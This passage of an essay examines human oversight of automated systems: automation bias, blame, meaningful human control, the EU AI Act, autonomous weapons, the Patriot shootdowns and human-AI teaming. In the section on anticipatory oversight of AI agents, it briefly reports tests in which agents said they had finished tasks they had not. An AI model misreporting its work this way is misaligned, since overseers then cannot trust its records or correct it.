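Accountability may help too. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, though Parasuraman and Manzey didn't consider the result conclusive. Organisations can also make it easier to correct the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A hospital that requires a form to reject a dose but only one click to approve it makes the pharmacist's problem worse.

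Planted errors give people something to find, as when airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. But their effect on attention may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, perhaps partly through practice.

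Planted errors are also the best way to find out whether a supervisor is checking the work. Say the hospital adds 100 wrong doses a month and intercepts them before they reach the ward. If the pharmacist catches 85, her long run of approvals is good evidence that the doses were right, but if she catches 5, it is little evidence of that.

### Quotas and blame

Employers can make careful supervision impossible. If the pharmacist has two hours to approve 400 doses, she has 18 seconds for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that studies have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure generally increases automation bias, but 1.2 seconds is too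 little time to read a patient's file.

Blame can also discourage people from overriding a machine. Let *p* be the chance that the robot is wrong, *A* the blame for approving a wrong dose and *R* the blame for rejecting a right one. A pharmacist who wants to avoid blame rejects a dose only if

p × A > (1 − p) × R, or p > R ÷ (A + R)

If a person checking a robot's doses gets nine times as much blame for rejecting a right dose as for approving a wrong one, rejecting a dose lowers her expected blame only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that the robot is wrong. Blame could plausibly be this uneven where a wrong approval looks like the robot's mistake and a wrong rejection looks like hers.

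After a serious accident, blame may shift to the person who failed to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

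The crash in Tempe partly fits her description. Prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The operator had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators, which is predictable when their job is to watch a car drive itself.

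*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same mismatch between responsibility and control in partly automated cars.

### A fifth condition

A pharmacist who normally catches most wrong doses has failed to use her control when she misses one, and the hospital can fairly ask her why. But this pharmacist would have approved the dose whatever the screen said, so even an obvious mistake by the robot would not have led her to stop it. Effective control includes the ability to intervene for good reason, which she has lost because she no longer notices the reasons.

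A supervisor who has stopped watching the robot can arguably still intervene, so she is still in control, as a driver who doesn't brake is still in control of the car. This argument is convincing if she would start looking as soon as something prompted her, or if most people in her job keep looking. It is much less convincing if the job wears down almost everyone who does it. When 86 per cent of testers approve a dangerous command, the next tester is formally able to refuse it but has little ability to do so in practice.

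Clarke's list therefore needs a fifth condition, which could be called "no working scrutiny". It is met when nobody who could intervene is examining the machine's decisions well enough to know when they should. This condition describes the supervisor and her job, whereas the other four mostly describe the machine and the arrangements around it. It is also a matter of degree, so a hospital would have to decide how many planted errors a supervisor can miss before the condition applies.

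The hospital can keep control even when the pharmacist loses it in this way, because her manager can measure what she catches, shorten her shifts, or give her fewer, harder cases. If nobody measures what she catches, the hospital has lost control too, and its managers are unlikely to know.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written part of this fifth condition into law. Article 14 of its AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

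| Overseers must be able to | Closest condition | What the clause leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | undetected out-of-bounds circumstances | The machine itself need not detect that it is out of bounds. |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | no working scrutiny | Awareness may not change what people do. |
| (c) interpret its output correctly | no comprehensible rationale | People can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. |
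| (d) decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | no alternative means | Nobody has to maintain another way to do the task. |
| (e) intervene, or stop it in a safe state | no handback | The machine need not start the transfer. |

Clause (e) also covers revocation and fallback. Clause (b) is the only one aimed at supervisors who could intervene but don't, and it requires very little. Zerilli and his co-authors cite studies in which explicitly briefing people about such risks did not reduce automation bias.

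Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the robot's maker can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital sets the quota. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time to look, though the Act doesn't mention it.

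Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless this would be disproportionate under EU or national law in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification matters because Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort, so two people who each expect the other to check may be no better than one.

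None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a type of system was already on the market before the relevant date, companies can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

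Many robots will come under different rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment takes AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the relevant parts of the Act, including its section on human oversight. The Commission will decide what a factory that employs someone to watch a robot must do under those requirements.

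## Whether a machine beyond recall can still be under control

An airbag has about a twentieth of a second to inflate after a crash begins. Nobody can approve or reverse the decision to inflate it, yet few drivers would say people have lost control of airbags.

Clarke's four conditions don't always end control when a person can still step in. It is harder to tell whether they end control of a machine that nobody can stop once it has started.

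### Four machines that nobody can call back

| Machine | Undetected out-of-bounds circumstances | No handback | No alternative means | No comprehensible rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Holds in older cars, which inflate the bag for a small child just as they would for an adult. | Holds. | Holds. Nobody could do the job by hand in time. | Does not hold. The car slowed down faster than a set limit. |
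| Mars rover on a 10-metre drive | Does not hold if the rover stops when it tilts or slips too much. | Holds until the drive ends. | Does not hold. Staff can forgo the drive. | Does not hold. A log records what the rover measured. |
| Buried landmine | Holds. A farmer sets it off as easily as a soldier, even years after the war. | Holds. | Does not hold. The army could post guards. | Does not hold. Something pressed on the plate. |
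| Homing missile | Holds if another vehicle with a similar signature drives into its view. | Holds after launch. | Does not hold. The gunner could use another weapon or not fire. | Does not hold. It steers towards whatever matches its target. |

Clarke's test requires only one condition to be met, so by that test people have lost control of all four machines, though they lose control of the rover only for the few minutes each drive lasts. That conclusion seems right for the landmine.

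It seems wrong for the airbag, because engineers decide how violent a crash must be to set it off, and they can change the design if it does harm. In the 1990s, American airbags killed a number of children and small adults in crashes they could otherwise have survived. Manufacturers made the bags less forceful and later added sensors that can switch off the passenger's bag when a child is in the seat. People controlled how airbags behave in general, even though nobody controlled any single inflation.

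The missile and the landmine meet the same two conditions, but their users differ in how well they can foresee, before releasing the weapon, what it will do. Clarke's list doesn't include this factor. A gunner who fires at a tank she can see, 20 seconds' flight away, has a good idea of what the missile will encounter, while a soldier who buries a mine has no idea who will walk there next year.

Clarke could reply that the gunner has still given up control, even if for a good reason. He is right if control means being able to change what a machine is doing now, but the theory of meaningful human control defines it differently.

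### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted more than a person somewhere in the process. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that adding a person doesn't guarantee anything if the machine works at a speed and scale no person can follow. But for several years nobody explained in detail what would make control meaningful.

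Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took their answer from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts:

- The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a good range of circumstances. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help sees the reason but can't act on it.
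- The process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing, for example. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result, because they chose the coin knowing how coins work.

The theory suits machines beyond recall because neither part requires the person to be able to change course at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two parts into the conditions of tracking and tracing.

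Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control therefore depends mainly on whether a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, rather than on who operates it.

We test for tracking by asking what the machine would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got new pictures right, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal.

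Tracing requires at least one designer or user to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what a weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon because she has had too little training. Together they know enough, but no one person meets the condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

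A modern airbag passes this test but fails Clarke's. It inflates in a severe crash and stays folded when the car hits a pothole, as its designers and the public want. Its engineers understand it and know they will be held responsible for it. Older airbags tracked people's reasons less well because they inflated even in front of a small child, despite the strong reason not to.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of it, because the weapon serves her reasons, even though they are bad. Such control can make clear who is to blame for a wrong, but it doesn't prevent the wrong. By this standard, an army that lays landmines to keep everybody, including farmers, out of a field might control them at first. It loses control when the war ends and it wants people to use the field again,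 because the mines still explode.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a machine must respond to them. A driverless car that won't speed when its passenger wants it to still responds to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws. Under the theory, people can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the car a separate lane.

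### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can work on. One of their examples is a program that scores recorded job interviews by the applicants' words, tone of voice and facial expressions, then lists those who pass.

| Property | What it requires | How the hiring program could fail |
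|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | People state where the system ought to work, as well as where it can. | It can score facial expressions, but nobody has asked whether an employer should judge people by them. |
| Compatible representations | People and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. | "Creativity" means one thing to the employer and something else in the software. |
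| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Those who must answer for the system can really influence it. | A manager has the final say but signs the list without assessing anyone. |
| Links between the machine's actions and people's decisions | People know when they are making a morally important decision, and others can find that decision later. | Nobody can discover who set the passing score. |

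The third property is an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than authority. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had full authority to brake and a great deal of responsibility, but watching the car drive itself had probably made her less able to use that authority.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property is stricter than tracing, because it requires a record that other people can inspect. The properties are a useful checklist, but there are no set thresholds for meeting them. The researchers expect the boundaries of a moral domain to stay blurred because people disagree about morals, and they want people rather than machines to decide what to do near those boundaries.

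### Overseeing an AI agent before it acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that take many small actions without asking. Its example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so approving each one would defeat its purpose.

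Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising students one of her main duties and would be unhappy if she saw the pattern.

This agent can pass Clarke's test and still fail the tracking condition. Suppose it receives the kind of messages it was built for, forwards the difficult ones to the professor, and gives a short, true reason for each refusal. Suppose also that she could answer all the messages herself. None of Clarke's conditions then holds, but her commitment to her students makes no difference to what the agent does. The fifth condition, no working scrutiny, would identify the problem only if scrutiny includes looking for patterns across many decisions.

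Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car might brake correctly for every pedestrian and still ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They propose that the user write down her distal reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It covers four things:

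- the purposes of the job, and which come first when they conflict
- what the agent may and may not do
- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case
- when it must stop and ask a person

The professor then lets the agent work, reviews the record of what it did and revises the agenda. She might not realise she had left her students out of it until she saw a week of refusals. The method supplements approvals and stop buttons, since the agenda also includes rules for when a person should step in.

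For this to work, the professor must be able to express her reasons without reducing them to a fixed list of rules. She must also be able to read the agent's record and change its instructions quickly. Baum and colleagues think people should postpone using high-risk agents that don't allow this. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would make the record unreliable.

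They also hold the professor "strictly answerable" for the agent. If it forwards a confidential manuscript, she has to explain and justify the agenda she gave it, whether or not she was at fault, but she isn't automatically to blame.

Revising an agenda every week is a good way to control an agent whose mistakes people can repair. The professor can apologise to the students and offer them new appointments. Weekly revision is much less useful for controlling a weapon, because the weapon's first mistake may kill someone.

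### Extending a person's will

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon they can't reach if they set tight enough limits before launch. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A weapon extends its user's will if the user understands it well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do.
2. Users can narrow what it could do by limiting its hardware, where and when it operates, and what it treats as a target.
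3. With suitable limits, whatever the weapon does is either what the user intended or a risk that the user knowingly accepted.
4. The user therefore controls the weapon, even without any contact with it after launch.

Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The user could keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are at home, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. If it has a range of five miles, it can't attack a city 50 miles away.

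The time limit does a lot of the work. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a tank enters the area at random, once every ten days on average. The chance of at least one such vehicle while the weapon is active is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

where *t* is the time in days.

| Time active | Chance that a civilian vehicle enters |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 in 43,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.4% |
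| 1 day | 10% |
| 30 days | 95% |

This helps explain why the missile and the landmine seem so different. International law already limits how long some weapons stay active. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

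Wood contrasts these "will-extending" weapons with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets. A person approves every strike, but the software's suggestion comes first and shapes the person's thinking. Someone who defers to the software has handed over the decision, like the pharmacist who approves every dose. Wood adds that good design and training can prevent this.

The argument also challenges the tracking condition. Wood imagines setting an office thermostat and forgetting that a colleague needs a warmer room for medical reasons. The thermostat doesn't respond to that need, but it is still under control, and the person who set it has made a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that their condition applies to the person and the thermostat together, in which case the person's forgetfulness is the failure to track.

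### When circumstances change after launch

Limits set beforehand work only as well as the assumptions behind them. Suppose a user launches the weapon at night because farmers should be at home, but a village has come under attack that evening and the roads are full of farmers fleeing on tractors.

Wood replies that this can happen with any weapon. Someone may step in front of a bullet after the trigger is pulled, and nobody can predict exactly where a grenade's fragments will go. Using a weapon that is too unpredictable may be unlawful, but on this view the user still controls it. Wood even holds that a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land.

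Controlling a weapon is therefore very different from controlling what it does to people. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to achieve goals reliably, and someone firing into the air can't reliably achieve much. Wood's argument is better at showing who is responsible for an attack than at showing that the attack will go as planned.

The comparison with grenades also has a limit. Testers can set off a thousand grenades and map where the fragments land. They can also test software that recognises targets, but its errors in a new place may not resemble its errors in the tests. Wood accepts part of this, ruling out weapons that keep learning in the field and assuming that users act in good faith. Wood concludes only that lack of control is not a reason to ban all such weapons, and there may be other reasons to ban them.

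In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different objection, which he called the responsibility gap. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, until neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. The machine can't take responsibility either, so when it does harm there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

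Tracing offers a partial answer. Like the drunk driver, a commander who launches a weapon knowing that she can't predict it is responsible for that choice. If she relied on test results that someone had falsified, that person is responsible instead. But if the programmers and the commander each have only half of the necessary understanding, responsibility can't be traced to anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this gap is real, and it can arise with a weapon that doesn't learn after it leaves the factory.

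An army could close the gap on paper by making one officer answerable for each weapon, much as Baum and colleagues make the professor answerable for her agent. The officer would then have to explain what happened. But without the training, information and time to set sensible limits, the officer would only be another moral crumple zone.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members.

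The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's coded identification signal, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby.

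The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the aircraft had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

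In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

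In the Tornado's case, a person decided to launch, but the computer had in effect chosen the target by classifying the aircraft as a missile. The software responded to a flight path and a missing reply instead of whether the aircraft was hostile, much as the other program responded to snow instead of wolves. The crew didn't know enough about the software's false alarms to correct it. They had less meaningful control than a gunner who picks out a tank herself and fires a missile she can't call back.

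### What governments and campaigners want

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. If a weapon can't complete its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions, it must stop or request further instructions. According to Wood, the directive also requires weapons to be understandable to trained operators, show their status clearly and come with clear procedures for switching them on and off. These rules combine limits set before launch with some of Clarke's safeguards, but the word "appropriate" leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

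*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, Wood's anti-tank weapon might be lawful in a desert, but a drone that hunts for people would not be. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued in a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November (*ICRC president*, 2026) that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

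Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also want binding bans and controls. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that these weapons could kill unlawfully and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. In 2016 the organisation called for human control over individual attacks, not just whole operations. Wood calls this kind of demand a ban in disguise and objects that it would also rule out defences against incoming missiles, which often have to act before a person could approve. The Patriot shootings show that such defences can also kill friendly crews, though a person was in charge of the Patriots that shot down the Tornado.

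The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The designation followed a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding international agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The decision then went to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

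Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

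Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds that the United States and Israel also resisted a binding agreement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

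The experts no longer use the phrase "meaningful human control", which Wood suggests some governments found too political. In their 2025 draft, they use "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and ask for weapons whose effects are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. "Context-appropriate" control could mean that a person approves each attack, or that a person sets limits before launch and then lets the weapon operate on its own. The experts have until 2028 to agree on which weapons need a person's approval and which need only limits.

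## Whether people should keep decisions that machines make better

Suppose the hospital's dispensing robot makes half as many serious mistakes as its pharmacists. The hospital could still let a pharmacist decide every change of dose. It would then have more control over its drugs, but more of its patients would be harmed.

Clarke would keep some decisions for people anyway. His rule for drones is to delegate only structured decisions, partly because well-trained people may judge unstructured cases better than a machine does, since they can tell when the usual approach doesn't apply and can weigh values consciously. He also cites a preference that he calls "arational". People who will suffer from a mistake would rather it came from an "understandably incompetent human" than from a "mysteriously incompetent machine".

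### Decisions without a procedure

Halving a dose whenever a kidney test falls below a set level is a structured decision, because somebody can write the procedure down. Deciding whether a confused patient can safely go home is unstructured, because almost any fact about the patient might matter and the doctor and the family may disagree about the goal.

Clarke (2014) argued against Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who thought that every decision was either structured, meaning that it could be made by a known procedure, or would become so once somebody found the procedure. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation within 25 years. Clarke took the failure of such predictions as evidence that machines would remain unable to make many decisions. He expected drones to behave unreliably and unpredictably if people delegated decisions to them that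 were not fully structured.

Machines have since learned from examples to make many unstructured decisions, even though nobody has found a procedure for making them. Nobody has written adequate rules for driving across a city, yet driverless taxis drive across cities with fewer crashes than people. In 1994 Clarke listed diagnosing problems as an important type of unstructured decision, and quoted Asimov's remark that "Find out what's wrong" is an order for a person, not a robot. Programmers now give AI agents that order every day. These machines are still unpredictable, as Clarke expected, but on many tasks they are more reliable than people.

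Clarke's first reason therefore no longer supports a general rule. People may still be better at recognising a case that nobody prepared for, since robots tend to do much worse on unfamiliar tasks, but a hospital would have to test that for each kind of decision. Clarke called the choice of what to automate provisional. He noted that decisions can also move back to people, for example when viruses mutate so fast that a diagnostic system's data go out of date.

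### Whose interests come first

Clarke's point about values is stronger. Suppose the hospital has one dose of a scarce drug and two patients who need it. The robot estimates that the drug would raise the first patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and the second's by 20, and its estimates are better than any doctor's. But the second patient is 40 years younger, and the estimates don't show how much that should count.

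Clarke argued that nobody can encode the conflicting values of everyone affected. If a machine settles such a conflict, its decision may reflect accidental values or those of the most powerful party. An AI model today could discuss the two patients as thoughtfully as an ethics committee, and might even predict the committee's decision. But the people affected have a claim to take part in the decision, object to it and replace those who decide badly, just as voters are still owed an election when its result can be forecast correctly. This part of the rule rests on that claim, so it holds even if machines become very good at reasoning about values.

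The hospital can often separate the two parts of the decision. It could agree on priorities with patients and staff, publish them, and let the robot apply them. This is harder when the values are hidden in a technical choice, such as how many needless emergency stops a car should make to avoid one collision.

Even the claim that a machine is better depends on what people count. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than people do, but objects that crash figures don't count the times they park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that the taxis spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving around empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars. A passenger and a cyclist could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the taxis are an improvement.

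### Preferring a human mistake

Clarke's second ground includes the practical point that people can guard against mistakes they understand. A nurse knows that a tired doctor may misplace a decimal point, so she checks for it, but she may have no idea what a neural network is likely to get wrong.

The rest of the preference is weaker, partly because it changes with circumstances. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched a program make mistakes often abandoned it for a human forecaster, even after seeing it do better than the human. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

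Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, thinks that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI agents resembles a moral panic, in which people judge a technology by its most alarming failures and discount its benefits. This comparison is unfair to people who worry about rare disasters, which can matter more than everyday performance. But preferring human mistakes also harms people, including some who never chose the risk. A patient who chooses a human doctor over a more accurate machine accepts the extra risk herself, while someone who drives instead of using a safer self-driving car also imposes that risk on pedestrians.

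### Millar and Kerr's argument

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, argue that people should sometimes give machines the final say. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some robots do things that their programmers can't predict from the code. Human experts are similar, since they can't fully state the rules behind their skill.
2. A robot counts as an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently does a well-defined set of tasks better, on average, than the average human expert.
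3. People should choose whatever the best evidence says is most likely to produce a good outcome, as doctors do when they choose a drug.
4. Some robots will become experts in this sense.
5. When such a robot disagrees with a human expert and there is no time to compare their reasons, people should therefore follow the robot.

Millar and Kerr see little difficulty when a doctor and a robot disagree and there is time to compare their reasons. They also accept that machines make obvious errors, as when IBM's program Watson took Toronto for a city in the United States on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But they doubt that a hospital could safely let doctors override the robot whenever its error seemed clear, because both sides of a disagreement tend to think the evidence clearly favors them. In their view, a doctor who overrides an expert robot and turns out to be right has had moral luck.

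Their main example shows how much the argument depends on its fourth premise. They expected Watson's descendants to become leading medical experts, but Watson's cancer software disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Watson's quiz win was poor evidence that it could treat patients. This doesn't refute the argument, because Watson never met the definition of an expert. The argument applies only where somebody has tested the robot on the task.

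Millar and Kerr acknowledge that if the robot's advice harms a patient, the hospital may have only the robot's record to offer in its defence. They imagine a robot that is right in nine out of ten disputed cases and a person who tends to score seven, and they admit that a preference for human intuition is a weak argument against such figures.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is the best-documented case of a machine that may meet their definition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the taxis drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.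 At the human rate, they would have had about 200.

| | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (few miles) |

The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies must report much smaller incidents than drivers do. About half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, which could make people look safer than they are. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so we can't tell from this result whether their cars are as safe.

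*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and separates 11 types of crash. It reports that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the independent IIHS figures are consistent with it.

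Both studies use an average that includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver is safer than that average, so the figures don't measure how much safer she would be in a Waymo. They are still useful to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because it has to plan for all of its drivers.

### People and AI working together

A hospital that combines the robot and the pharmacist may get worse results than it would from whichever is better alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations.

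The result depended on who was better to begin with, as two of the experiments illustrate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fake hotel reviews from real ones | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at a task generally knew when to trust it, while people who were worse did not, and made its results worse by interfering. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested weaker AI than people use now. Very few divided the work between people and AI in advance. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

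Later medical studies have had mixed results. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 did clearly better than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used written cases in which the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts, so they don't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor on a ward.

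MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, instead divided the work between software and radiologists. Software scored the X-rays of about 53,000 women for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. This approach found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading than in a similar group whose images two radiologists read as usual. The radiologists could also see the software's marks, which may explain some of the improvement.

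### When an override helps

Suppose a machine makes a yes-or-no decision, the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, and a person can reverse the decision. Reversing a wrong decision corrects it, and reversing a right one spoils it. If a person overrides *n* decisions and a share *q* of them were wrong, the number of right decisions changes by

nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1)

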